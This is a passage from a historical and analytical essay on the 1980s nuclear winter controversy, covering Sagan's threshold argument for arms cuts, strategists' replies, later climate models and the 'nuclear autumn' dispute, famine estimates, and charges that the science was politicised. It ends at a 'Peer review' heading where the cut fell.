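In *‘The Dark Nuclear Winter’*, a newspaper column about the conference, Nader reported asking Sagan for the minimum number of weapons that could cause a nuclear winter. Sagan answered that 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons each, or "the equivalent of 100 megatons", could do it. The column doesn't mention that in the TTAPS calculation all of them explode over city centers. Nader then reasoned that even a threshold of 1,000 Mt would be less than a tenth of the two arsenals, treating total megatonnage as the deciding factor.

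### The argument in Foreign Affairs

Sagan opened by asking for higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions. His argument after that can be set out in five steps:

1. A nuclear war above a certain size would cause a climatic catastrophe. It would ruin the attacker as well as the victim, along with countries that had no part in the war.
2. That size is very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads, and the superpowers have about 18,000.
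3. As long as arsenals are above the threshold, everyone's survival depends on all the leaders and control systems of all the nuclear powers, now and indefinitely. Leaders and machines sometimes fail.
4. About 1,000 warheads are enough for deterrence, since governments in the 1950s and 1960s publicly described arsenals of that order as an unmistakable deterrent.
5. The nuclear powers should therefore reduce the world's arsenals to below the threshold.

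Sagan estimated that the American arsenal had crossed the threshold for nuclear winter in about 1953 and the Soviet arsenal in about 1966, so every leader since then had run the risk without knowing it.

Sagan also estimated how much worse extinction would be than an ordinary nuclear war. He assumed that the population stays constant, people live for about 100 years, and the species lasts another ten million years, which means some 500 trillion people are still to be born. By that measure, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions. Even one chance in a thousand of extinction would count for about a thousand times as much as the certain deaths of 500 million people, so the probability hardly matters. This conflicts with the demand for higher standards of evidence, because very weak evidence would be enough to justify almost any arms cut. Sagan recognized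 that larger death tolls would not move some policymakers, and he spent most of the article on military doctrine.

There he argued both that nuclear winter should deter a calculating leader from striking first and that the world must disarm because leaders don't always calculate. The arguments are compatible, but they need different amounts of evidence. A reasonable chance that the theory is right is enough to justify disarming as insurance against accidents and madness. But the theory can deter an attack only if the attacker believes it. Sagan made this point when he wrote that a doomsday machine is useless if the adversary doesn't know about it.

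The claim that a first strike would be suicide was also one of the weaker parts of the physics. Sagan counted about 1,050 American and 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles, plus several dozen bases and command posts on each side. At two or three warheads per target, a convincing first strike would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at 2,000 to 3,000 large ground-level explosions, so even on his own figures such an attack might only just reach it. Most of these explosions would raise dust, which Muench and colleagues did not expect to cause a disaster, so the claim depended on large fires around the targets. Sagan had a better case if the victim retaliated, because he thought 500 warheads, a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal, would be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe if they fell on cities.

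His proposed cut of 90 percent was also less exact than it looked. It would leave the superpowers with about 1,800 warheads, near the top of his range for the threshold, and Britain, France and China had many hundreds more. Yet Sagan wrote that prudent policy would assume a threshold below the bottom of the range. That would mean fewer than 500 warheads worldwide, a cut of more than 97 percent. He compared two proposals then being discussed in Washington. "Build-down", which let each side modernize if it retired more warheads than it added, would not bring the superpowers below the threshold until about 2020. "Deep cuts", which began by halving the arsenals, could do it by 2000.

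### Doubts about a threshold

A sharp threshold gave Sagan a definite goal between a freeze and complete disarmament. Below it, he wrote, no combination of computer failure, miscalculation and "madness in high office" could unleash nuclear winter. If the danger instead declines gradually, there is no safe number of weapons, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Martin thought the idea of a threshold was convenient for policy, and noted that later researchers had discounted or qualified it. He cited, among others, a 1986 volume whose authors included Ackerman and Turco, two of the five TTAPS scientists.

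According to Sagan, smoke would have "only minor effects" below a threshold of about 100 Tg and rapidly growing effects above it. But light fades gradually as smoke builds up, and in the earlier example of the northern belt, 50 Tg blocks about 60 percent of the direct sunlight. Temperature need not follow sunlight exactly, but it is hard to see why 50 Tg would do little harm.

The shape of that decline still gives Sagan some support. Because it levels off near darkness, halving a very large arsenal might hardly soften the winter. Only deep cuts would reduce the smoke to a level where each further cut makes a real difference. This is a decent argument for going well beyond a freeze, and it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't show that 1,000 warheads, or any other number, would be safe.

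The number of warheads is also a poor guide to the amount of smoke. The TTAPS attack on only military targets used 2,250 warheads, more than twice as many as the 100 Mt attack on cities, but TTAPS assumed that the military attack produced no smoke.

This is a problem for the fourth step of the argument, because the attack on cities uses about as many warheads as Sagan thought sufficient for deterrence. Countries with small arsenals also have a reason to aim them at cities. A few hundred warheads can't destroy a large missile force, but they can deter an enemy by threatening to destroy its society. An attack with 1,000 warheads, all aimed at cities, could therefore produce more smoke than a larger attack on remote silos. A world with only 1,000 warheads would still be much safer than the world of 1983, whose arsenals could destroy both cities and silos. Sagan saw part of the problem, and wrote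 that as arsenals approached the threshold, the powers would have to limit the size of warheads as well as their number, to reduce the burning of cities.

Thirty years later, *Winter-safe deterrence* (Baum, 2015) proposed a worldwide limit of 50 nuclear weapons, a tenth of the low end of Sagan's range. Baum argued that a larger war is more likely to cause a global catastrophe and that this probability should be kept low. The proposal allows the limit to be revised as research improves. Such a limit is easier to defend than one based on a physical threshold, but it plainly depends on how much risk people will accept.

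A threshold could even encourage some kinds of nuclear war. Sagan worried that a country might launch an attack just below it, hoping the victim would not retaliate for fear of crossing it. He answered that nobody could count on such restraint. Weiner's *Really Cold War*, printed in the Harvard Crimson in February 1984, came close to the reasoning he feared. Weiner accepted the TTAPS findings and concluded that NATO could deter a Soviet invasion by threatening to use small battlefield nuclear weapons, since neither side would dare to escalate towards the threshold.

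### The strategists' replies

Several strategists accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, but they rejected Sagan's remedy. They argued that a government could reduce the danger by choosing weapons and targets less likely to set cities on fire, without giving up most of its arsenal.

Sagan had expected this reply. He wrote that the guidance system of the new Pershing II missile reportedly brought its warhead to within about 40 meters of the target, and that a one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three meters underground before exploding would dig a crater about 60 meters across. Warheads of 1 to 10 kilotons could therefore destroy hardened silos while starting few fires, and he conceded that several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. He objected that they would be "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because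 they would remove the penalty that made a first strike suicidal. The changeover would also be dangerous, because for years both sides would have the new warheads and still keep enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter.

Philip Romero of RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, was less alarmed by the prospect. Romero (1984), in *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy*, also expected that burrowing warheads could eventually let countries fight a nuclear war without causing a nuclear winter. Such wars would probably last longer, because each side would struggle to find worthwhile targets. Romero added that the move towards small, accurate weapons had begun before TTAPS and that nuclear winter might only speed it up.

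Albert Wohlstetter, one of the best-known American strategists, replied to the disarmers in "Between an Unfree World and None: Increasing Our Choices", published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1985. Sagan had thanked Wohlstetter and Teller, among others, for discussing or reviewing his own article. Wohlstetter wanted weapons precise enough to destroy military targets without burning cities, so that a president facing an attack would have choices other than surrender and mass destruction. In this view, the prospect of nuclear winter was a reason not to threaten cities, which a small arsenal would have to do to deter an attack.

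This objection is serious because it applies to the step from the physics to the number of warheads, but it holds only if governments fight as planned. Sagan's third step was that leaders and machines fail, and a country that keeps thousands of warheads and promises to avoid cities may break its promise in the middle of a war. Many military targets are also in or near cities. A treaty could not settle the matter either because, as Sagan pointed out, a missile's owner could change its target coordinates back an hour after inspectors checked them.

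The Reason article reversed Sagan's conclusion most completely. It called a freeze the worst possible response, because it would preserve the older Soviet weapons that were most likely to cause severe atmospheric effects. It recommended civil defense, new weapons, and the space-based missile defense that Reagan had proposed in March 1983. Sagan had already argued that missile defense would not be enough, since even optimists expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking warheads to get through. If the superpowers fired all their warheads, that would mean 900 to 5,400 explosions, and even the low figure falls within his range for the threshold. This is a good argument against relying on defense while arsenals are large, but a much weaker one once they are small.

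Another reply was that nuclear winter made deterrence stronger. Weiner argued that the superpowers no longer needed forces able to survive a first strike, because nuclear winter would harm the attacker even without retaliation. The Pentagon refused to rely on this, writing in its March 1985 report to Congress that "we cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope" (quoted by Scouras and colleagues).

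Nuclear winter might have weakened deterrence in Europe. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means, but this threat would be hard to believe if carrying it out would also destroy NATO's own members. In another RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) concluded that the European allies would have one more reason to doubt the American commitment to defend them. Gertler thought that the United States might have to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on enhanced-radiation weapons, or neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and cause less blast and fire. Unlike Weiner, Gertler expected the distinction between battlefield weapons and other nuclear weapons to disappear. Gertler also expected countries in the Southern Hemisphere to become the world's main food suppliers after a nuclear war, and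 wanted American policy towards them to take account of this.

In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, the political scientists Rueter and Kalil reviewed the debate in 1991 and found that most participants had used nuclear winter to support what they already believed. Hawks used it to argue for new weapons, limited nuclear strikes and missile defense. Doves used the same findings to argue for arms control, disarmament or a policy of mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy its society. A smaller group in the center reasoned more flexibly. Some doves' defense of mutual assured destruction is awkward for Sagan's case, because that policy relies on threatening to burn cities.

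## Later models and the dispute over a nuclear autumn

Between 1984 and 1990, climate modelers replaced TTAPS's single column of air with three-dimensional models of the whole atmosphere, which produced less cooling for the same amount of smoke. In the summer of 1986, two of these modelers wrote in Foreign Affairs that the apocalyptic version of nuclear winter had become very improbable. Many readers took this as a refutation of the whole theory, although the two modelers still expected grave damage to harvests. An international study had also just explained how hunger could kill more people than the weapons.

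### Early simulations and two large reviews

A three-dimensional model, or general circulation model, divides the atmosphere into boxes a few hundred kilometers wide and calculates how temperature, wind and moisture change in each. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, working in the Soviet Union, ran the first such simulations of a nuclear war, according to Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*. An early American simulation, by Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, appeared in Nature in March 1984. They placed an even layer of smoke with an optical depth of 3 over the northern middle latitudes and ran the model for 20 days. Under July conditions, parts of the continents froze within days, even though this model included winds that brought heat from the oceans. However, the model did not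 allow the smoke to move or rain to remove it.

In early 1983, months before TTAPS announced their results, the Defense Department asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to examine the problem. The council's 18-member committee released its report in December 1984. The committee was not wholly independent of the earlier work, since it included Turco and Toon of TTAPS as well as Birks, but it also had two retired admirals. Knox circulated the report's summary to colleagues at the Livermore laboratory, including Teller, in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (1984).

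The committee assumed a war of 6,500 Mt, about half the world's arsenal, with 1,500 Mt falling on targets in or near some 1,000 large urban areas. It also assumed that rain from the fire clouds would immediately remove half the urban smoke. This left 180 Tg of smoke, not far below the TTAPS baseline. The committee concluded that severe climatic effects could occur, but it would not endorse any specific figure. Better data might show weaker effects than in its baseline case, or stronger and longer-lasting ones.

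Some reviewers of the draft wanted the committee to conclude only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, partly because people might mistake a report with no conclusions for a refutation. Knox thought the report "could have been better" because it played down the uncertainty about smoke from forest and city fires. He suspected that this uncertainty was larger than the uncertainty about the early removal of smoke by rain.

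The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international scientific body, followed with a larger study in two volumes dated 1985, one on the atmosphere and one on ecology and farming. The *Executive Summary* to the first volume describes its approach as a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case estimates. For a war of about 6,000 Mt, SCOPE expected 50 to 150 Tg of smoke to remain after the first rain. In summer, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40°C within days. Average summer temperatures across the northern middle latitudes could fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks or more. SCOPE had therefore described something like a nuclear autumn before the article in *Foreign Affairs*.

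### Why the cooling became smaller

The largest correction came from the ocean heat that winds carry over the land. TTAPS had made only a rough allowance for it in their text. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, pointed out that they had expected it to reduce the cooling by 70 percent along coasts, as well as by about 30 percent inland. A drop of 35°C would then become one of about 25°C inland and 10°C on the coast. A three-dimensional model calculates the effect place by place, and in it cold air from the land also reaches regions that rarely see frost.

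Accounting for the seasons, which TTAPS had averaged out, reduced the predicted cooling for many possible wars, because there is much less solar heat to lose in winter. SCOPE thought that in many areas the weather after a winter war might at first be hard to distinguish from an occasional severe winter.

Patchy smoke also lets more light through than an even layer of the same total mass. Suppose the average optical depth is 2.7, which lets about 7 percent of direct sunlight through if the smoke is even. If half the area has an optical depth of 4.7 and the other half 0.7, the first half gets about 1 percent of the light and the second about 50 percent, for an average of 25 percent. The ground under the thick half is colder than it would be under even smoke. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report, describes a simulation of the third day after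 a war in which patches of about a million square kilometers had an optical depth above 20. The committee expected winds to fill many of the gaps over the continents within two days, so patchiness would matter most at the start.

Rain was harder to model. Three-dimensional models could calculate where rain would fall and which smoke it would reach, and in these models rain cleared the lower air fairly quickly. But their grid boxes were far too large to represent the rain clouds above individual fires, so modelers had to assume how much smoke those clouds removed on the first day. SCOPE assumed 30 to 50 percent and called this a major uncertainty. The Air Force simulations by Muench and colleagues had mostly found less than 5 percent. If those simulations were right, the two committees had assumed that too much smoke was removed at the start, and so had underestimated the later cooling from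 the fires they assumed.

### Smoke that lifts itself

The new models made the outlook worse in one respect, because they showed that air warmed by the dark smoke rises and carries the smoke with it. The National Research Council committee noted in its 1984 report that no existing general circulation model fully included this loop, in which smoke changes the winds and the winds then move the smoke.

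Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, added the loop in work published in 1985 and 1986. Toon of TTAPS was a co-author. In their July simulations, the heated smoke rose well above its release height. The boundary between the weather below and the stratosphere above would normally lie over most of the smoke, but the heating created a new boundary beneath it. Rain then could not reach the remaining smoke, which stayed in the air much longer than earlier modelers had assumed.

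The effect also depends on the season, because it needs strong sunlight. SCOPE estimated that in a war between spring and early autumn, the effect could lengthen the smoke's life from days to several months or more. Some smoke would also drift into the Southern Hemisphere, where it would be winter. SCOPE expected the middle latitudes there to cool by no more than several degrees. In the north, smoke that reached stable layers of air might stay for a year or more and cool the world by several degrees.

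In three-dimensional models, the first weeks were therefore less cold, but a longer period of milder cooling remained possible. Sagan considered the duration of the cooling perhaps the greatest remaining uncertainty, and noted that chemical reactions high in the atmosphere might also destroy some of the soot. Modelers in the 1980s could not settle the question with simulations that covered only weeks or months, and it became central again in models published since 2007.

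The main estimates, including two described below, compare as follows:

| Study | Model | Smoke | Season | Cooling of northern land | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Three-dimensional, with fixed smoke | Optical depth 3, or about 165 Tg | July | Parts of the continents below freezing within days | 20 days simulated |
| National Research Council, 1985 | One-dimensional baseline, with a review of other models | 180 Tg | Left open | No specific figure endorsed | Less light than on a very cloudy day for about two weeks |
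| SCOPE, 1985 | One- to three-dimensional | 50–150 Tg | Spring to early autumn | 20–40°C under dense patches; regional average like autumn or early winter | Weeks or more; several degrees for a year or more possible |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Three-dimensional, with smoke that heats and moves the air | About 170 Tg | July | Tens of degrees in places | Smoke lasts much longer than in earlier models |
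| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Three-dimensional, with moving smoke | About 180 Tg | July | Roughly 10–15°C on average | Weeks |
| TTAPS, 1990 | Review of three-dimensional results | A range of likely amounts | Midsummer | 10–20°C on average, up to 35°C locally | Longer-lived smoke, with persistent effects in the south |

Some of the figures are averages over a whole region and others are the largest drop in any one place, so a reader can make the estimates agree or disagree by choosing which figures to compare.

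### How much smoke?

The amount of smoke was an input to the climate models, so improving the models did not settle how much there would be. The National Research Council's figure of 180 Tg was about four times the amount at which the ground becomes nearly dark, so moderate errors in that figure would have had little effect on the predicted cooling. Below about 40 to 50 Tg, however, the council's committee expected the cooling to weaken rapidly as the smoke decreased. The low end of SCOPE's range was close to that level.

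In 1985 R. D. Small and B. W. Bush calculated that attacks outside cities would burn only a tenth to a hundredth as much fuel as earlier studies had assumed. Researchers for SCOPE then questioned some of Small and Bush's assumptions and raised the estimate about tenfold. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) reported this dispute but argued that it hardly mattered because most of the dangerous smoke would come from cities.

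Turco also pointed to plastics, which give off black, sooty smoke when they burn. He estimated that the main industrial countries had about 400 Tg of plastics and synthetic fibers in use, and thought these alone would seem to guarantee some effects like those of a nuclear winter. His figures do not quite support a guarantee. Spread over the whole globe, the smoke from plastics would have an absorption optical depth of 0.1 to 1.2, and the low end of that range is half the level of about 0.2 at which the models he cited found great disturbance.

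*Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, published in Nature in November 1986, combined the published estimates for each factor that determines the optical depth of the smoke. The resulting range was wide enough to allow either comparatively minor effects on climate or massive ones. This supports Knox's complaint about the 1984 report. Neither the severe nor the mild forecasts could be treated as established, because both depended on which smoke estimates were chosen.

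### Thompson and Schneider's reappraisal

Thompson and Schneider (1986) published *Nuclear winter reappraised* in Foreign Affairs, where Sagan had argued for deep arms cuts. Both had worked on the 1984 simulation with fixed smoke, so they were revising their own result as well as that of TTAPS. In their newer simulations, winds moved the smoke and rain removed some of it. The northern middle latitudes cooled much less in July than in the 1983 calculation, and the worst of the cold ended within weeks.

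"Nuclear Winter Reappraised" concluded that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". This undercut Sagan's policy argument. If climate change after a nuclear war was very unlikely to threaten the human species, then the calculation that treated extinction as a million times worse than an ordinary nuclear war lost most of its force, as did the claim that an attacker would commit suicide even without retaliation.

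Thompson and Schneider still expected serious damage to agriculture, including in countries that took no part in the war. July temperatures in Iowa average about 24°C, so an average cooling of 12°C would bring October weather before the corn was ripe.

The milder result became known as "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall". The name made it easy to misread, because most people look forward to autumn and farmers have usually finished much of their harvest by the time it turns cold. The public had first heard of the theory as a forecast of months of frost, so a forecast without it could seem to refute the theory. Russell Seitz, a critic of TTAPS, published an essay that autumn with the subtitle "'Nuclear Winter' Melts Down". Thompson and Schneider rejected this use of their work. Although the climate effects they had found were small compared with the 1983 forecast, they still considered them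 large relative to what crops can tolerate.

The sponsors of the 1983 campaign were partly responsible for the misreading because they had emphasized the end of the world. If they had emphasized failed harvests instead, a correction from 35°C to 12°C of cooling would have changed much less.

### Hunger outside the war zone

The strongest reason to keep worrying was the finding in SCOPE's second volume that hunger after a large nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions, including people in countries that no weapon had hit. Harwell and Harwell (1985), in *Integration of Effects on Human Populations*, reported that most studies estimated several hundred million deaths from blast, heat and local fallout. A World Health Organization study that assumed attacks on cities around the world estimated 1.1 billion.

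Harwell and Harwell did not expect cold to kill a large share of the survivors directly, as long as people had warm clothing and fuel, but they did expect a severe food shortage. They calculated how many people each country could feed if it lost a whole growing season and received no imports. To get an upper limit on that number, they assumed that each country would distribute its stored food perfectly and waste none of it on people who would later starve. Even if the war came when stores were at their usual middle level, starvation would kill more people than the weapons. The death toll would be much higher if the war came just before the harvest, when stores are lowest.

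This was a test of vulnerability, and Harwell and Harwell wrote that they were not predicting a year without any harvest. They could not say how large an area would lose its crops. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* to the second volume puts "the majority of the world's population" at risk of starvation under such conditions, which is easy to misquote as a forecast that most people would starve.

The case for widespread hunger doesn't depend on the total loss of a harvest, though. Harwell and Harwell also estimated how many people 15 countries could support in the long run, after they had used up their stores. All grain would go to people instead of livestock, on a subsistence diet of 2,000 calories a day. They found that:

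- With no change in climate, but without food imports and with much less fuel, fertilizer and pesticide, the countries could support 60 to 130 percent of their existing population.
- With an additional cooling of 1 to 5°C and 10 to 50 percent less rain, they could support about 30 to 80 percent.

If the second range applied to the whole world, one to a few billion people would die, not counting deaths from the weapons or from hunger in the first year. Adding these tolls together would overstate the total, because each death reduces the demand for food. One of Martin's objections to the biologists' 1983 paper was that it left out the grain people could save by not feeding it to animals. Harwell and Harwell included this grain in their calculation and still found a severe shortage in the colder cases.

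Japan could starve if it lost its grain imports, even without any change in its weather. If its people ate all the grain directly, its harvest and imports together could feed about one and a half times its population, but its harvest alone could feed only about half. Australia, by contrast, imported almost no grain. Famines can also kill more people than the loss of food alone would suggest. Harwell and Harwell cited the Bengal famine of 1943, in which about 3 million people died after a loss of only about 10 percent of the rice, along with economic and social disruption.

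Crops are sensitive enough to cold for a nuclear autumn to matter. Harwell and Harwell reported that a drop of 5 to 7°C in the average temperature of a growing season would severely limit or eliminate the yield of most crops, and that a drop of 1 to 3°C was enough to harm some. Timing can matter more than the average. A cooling of 12°C for five or six weeks of a four-month season would lower the season's average by only about 4°C, but a brief spell near freezing can destroy a grain crop. Rice can fail after nights of 10 to 15°C at the wrong stage of growth, even though the plants survive.

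A smaller temperature drop would therefore protect the harvest less than it seems. SCOPE pointed out that even the smaller drops atmospheric scientists estimated could devastate agriculture. This argument is much stronger for a summer war than for a winter one, when a few cold weeks might pass before planting. It would also be considerably weaker if the fires produced very little smoke. But a war in any season would still bring the loss of trade, fuel and fertilizer.

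The same calculations weaken the claim about extinction. Harwell and Harwell estimated that natural ecosystems alone could support probably less than 1 percent of the existing population, and even less if the war damaged those ecosystems. This would be a catastrophe, but 1 percent was still nearly 50 million people. The estimate also assumed a total collapse of farming, which they did not predict.

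Sagan used SCOPE's work less carefully. He cited it for an estimate that the planet could support only 10 percent of its population if every nation had to live on local agriculture without outside help. Harwell and Harwell's figure for nearly the same situation was 60 to 130 percent, and even their colder cases did not fall below about 30 percent.

### The argument with Sagan and Turco

Foreign Affairs printed a correspondence on the reappraisal later in 1986. Sagan and Turco defended the original work, George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel wrote as skeptics of nuclear winter, and Thompson and Schneider replied. Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, favored arms control, so the division was not simply between hawks and doves.

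Sagan and Turco each set out their side at length in papers for a medical symposium published the same year. Turco claimed that, with "proper comparisons", the new models' temperature drops were very similar to those of 1983, and that land could still cool by up to 35°C within a week in the summer half of the year. Sagan added that most estimates of the cooling after a midsummer war had stayed at about 10 to 25°C since the first TTAPS paper.

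Thompson and Schneider's average falls within Sagan's range, so the two sides were closer on the physics than their language suggests. Some of the difference came from comparing Turco's maximum with Thompson and Schneider's average. But Sagan and Turco were comparing the new results with the 1983 figures after correcting those figures for ocean heat. The 1983 abstract and most of Sagan's figures in Foreign Affairs did not include that correction. Sagan and Turco could fairly say that the original paper had anticipated it, but they were less fair in suggesting that the public forecast had not changed.

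They also disagreed about how certain the science had to be before it should affect policy. Sagan complained that some people wanted to ignore nuclear winter until scientists were sure of it, even though military planners routinely prepared for the worst that the Soviet Union might do. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with an unknown number of cartridges in the revolver, arguing that nobody would pull the trigger just because only one chamber might be loaded.

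The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wanted to wait for certainty, but not to Thompson and Schneider, who had accepted that the risk to food was serious and questioned only the apocalyptic outcome. It also assumes that at least one chamber is probably loaded, and whether that is reasonable depends on the outcome the cartridge represents. The assumption was reasonable for a failed harvest after a large summer war, but neither the climate models nor SCOPE's food calculations supported it for human extinction.

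Sagan continued to defend the biologists' cautious wording on human extinction, and added that most species that have ever lived are now extinct. That fact is of little use in estimating the probability of human extinction, because most of those species had no farms, stored food or clothing. The later work had made Sagan's own stronger phrases from 1983 the hardest to defend.

### What remained in 1990

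In January 1990 TTAPS published their revision in Science, "Climate and Smoke: An Appraisal of Nuclear Winter". They now estimated that a full-scale war in midsummer would cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C. Some places could cool by as much as 35°C, and some could still freeze in summer. They put more weight than before on long-lived smoke in the upper atmosphere, the failure of monsoon rains and damage to the ozone layer.

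Journalists and scientists summed up the same body of work in opposite ways. In May 1989, The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* presented the theory as making a comeback in a much less frightening form. Rueter and Kalil cite the climate scientist Alan Robock's September 1989 article, "New Models Confirm Nuclear Winter", and a January 1990 New York Times report on the TTAPS revision, "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Both titles were defensible, because the new models confirmed that smoke could cause severe cooling and TTAPS had reduced their original estimates of how severe it would be.

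By then, the 1983 figure of average land temperatures near −23°C for months, largely regardless of season, was no longer credible as a central estimate, and TTAPS themselves had replaced it. Nobody had found support for human extinction, though Sagan never formally gave up the possibility. He and Turco also kept the threshold. According to Rueter and Kalil, Sagan and Turco wrote that if research put it at about a hundred weapons for each side, the world should move quickly to abolish nuclear weapons.

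Every major review accepted the basic mechanism, that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the continents. Muench and colleagues, writing for the Air Force, found serious consequences far from the fighting even though estimates of the cooling from a given amount of soot had fallen. SCOPE's warning about hunger had also held up. It depended on a large disruption of farming and trade but did not require months of frost or a sharp threshold. How much of that disruption would come from the climate still varied with the amount of smoke.

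## The charge that the science was political

In the autumn of 1986 Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard, published an essay accusing TTAPS and their supporters of presenting disarmament politics as science. It ran in The National Interest, a foreign policy journal that favored American military strength, and the Wall Street Journal printed a version. Seitz later reposted the newspaper article on a blog, in a post titled *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*.

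Seitz and other critics made four charges: that TTAPS chose their inputs to get a dire result, that they avoided normal peer review, that public claims went beyond what the papers supported, and that the idea served Soviet propaganda or even began as it. The charge about public claims is the best founded, and the claim of a Soviet origin is the least.

### Who the critics were

Several critics wanted a strong nuclear deterrent. Seitz feared that NATO could no longer deter a Soviet invasion if it believed any nuclear war would ruin the climate. Teller wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war in order to prevent one, and was promoting Reagan's missile defense plan. Howard Maccabee, the physician who wrote the 1985 article in Reason, had just been president of Doctors for Disaster Preparedness.

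George Rathjens had the opposite politics and chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for arms control, but he still thought the public had been badly misled. Kerry Emanuel, a climate scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in a letter to Nature about scientific integrity. Nature's editor, John Maddox, wrote an editorial headed "Nuclear winter not yet established" for the issue of March 1, 1984, which also carried the simulation by Covey, Schneider and Thompson. Maddox wanted people to wait to discuss some of the consequences until scientists understood the assumptions better.

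The historian Paul Rubinson describes a similar division, according to ISSF, a forum that reviews research on international security. Sagan's open dislike of the arms race drew attacks from supporters of the Cold War such as Teller and from scientists who thought advocacy threatened their objectivity.

Some of the critics had long doubted environmental warnings in general. Martin noted that Maddox had published the book The Doomsday Syndrome in 1972, and that the physicist S. Fred Singer had earlier made calculations that undercut fears about supersonic aircraft and ozone. Ehrlich, on the other side, had warned for years that ecosystems were fragile. A record like this is a reason to check someone's assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are wrong.

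*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, gives a less innocent account of some of the doubters. It describes how a few physicists cast doubt on evidence of several kinds of harm. bleu255's *1985 Science Letter On a "Nuclear Winter", S. Fred Singer*, a web page that draws on the book, describes how the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to answer scientists who opposed missile defense. The institute's first chairman was Frederick Seitz (not Russell Seitz), who had worked for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Its co-founder William Nierenberg led a White House panel on acid rain and altered the summary of the panel's report without the other members' permission. The report also included an appendix by Singer that the other members had not approved.

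Singer attacked TTAPS in a letter to Science in 1985. He argued that thunderstorms and rain would quickly clear the air, and asked whether it was ethical to ignore wars with less dramatic effects. The Air Force's simulations of burning cities, described earlier, mostly contradict his claim about early rain. But his question about which wars to study was reasonable, and Martin, who sympathized with the peace movement, raised much the same one.

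Organized efforts to cast doubt explain only a fairly small part of the controversy. They don't explain the criticism from Rathjens or Emanuel, and the corrections that changed the forecast most came from climate modelers who thought the danger was real.

### The choice of inputs

Seitz wrote that TTAPS had leaned towards the worst case for dozens of numbers, and compared its result to 40 coin tosses that all come up heads. He thought the odds of this approached those of being dealt a royal flush, but they are far longer, about one in a trillion against one in 650,000. The comparison is also wrong because the result did not depend on every input being right. An underestimate of one input may offset an overestimate of another, and the baseline included so much smoke that a moderate error would hardly have changed the darkness.

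The charge is stronger when it is more specific. Maccabee pointed out that TTAPS spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere, all at once, and that any gap in a real cloud would let in more light. He also noted that, for the 100 Mt attack on cities, TTAPS assumed that a larger share of the burned fuel in inner cities became smoke than in its baseline. This helped make a small war look almost as bad as a large one. But the Air Force's reviewers found that TTAPS had mostly filled gaps in the data with middle values. The tilt towards a severe result came mainly from its simple model, its neglect of ocean heat and its choice of which cases to feature.

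An unpublished study from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, is the best evidence that politics did not produce the basic result. The National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes the study, which MacCracken and colleagues completed in August 1983, more than two months before the public launch. They assumed a war of 5,300 Mt, with about 6,300 warheads, that burned 13,000 Tg of fuel. They calculated that light at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere would fall by at least 90 percent and that land there would cool by an average of 5 to 10°C, and by up to 30°C in places. The team judged this to be in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS.

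Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to want to find severe cooling. Teller, its director emeritus, hoped to refute the theory, but conceded in Nature in 1984 that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter. The study was not fully independent, however. Crutzen and Birks had inspired it, the TTAPS draft was already circulating, and the team had to assume that smoke would leave the air at the normal rate, which they called "clearly not valid". The average cooling it found was far below the TTAPS baseline of about 35°C. The study therefore supports the TTAPS claim that smoke could cause severe cooling, but also the critics' claim that the headline figure was too high.

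By 1990 the two sides' numbers had moved much closer together. Rathjens told the New York Times, in an article that Seitz's blog reprints, that he had calculated a drop of about 9°C after a full-scale war in midsummer. TTAPS had just published an average drop of 10 to 20°C. Rathjens had used smoke estimates from Richard Small, who estimated that at most 1,475 Tg of material could burn in the United States. Turco assumed 5,075 Tg for the whole war. Even if Europe and the Soviet Union each had as much fuel as the United States, which Small denied, the total from Small's figure would be only 4,425 Tg.

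Critics also used evidence selectively. Maccabee treated the 1815 eruption of Tambora as a natural experiment that counted against TTAPS, because it put about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere but cooled the Northern Hemisphere by less than 1°C. But volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, while soot absorbs it. US intelligence analysts, who were unsympathetic to the theory, made nearly the same comparison in 1984 and concluded that 200 million tons of smoke and dust from a nuclear war could do more harm than Tambora.

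### Peer review

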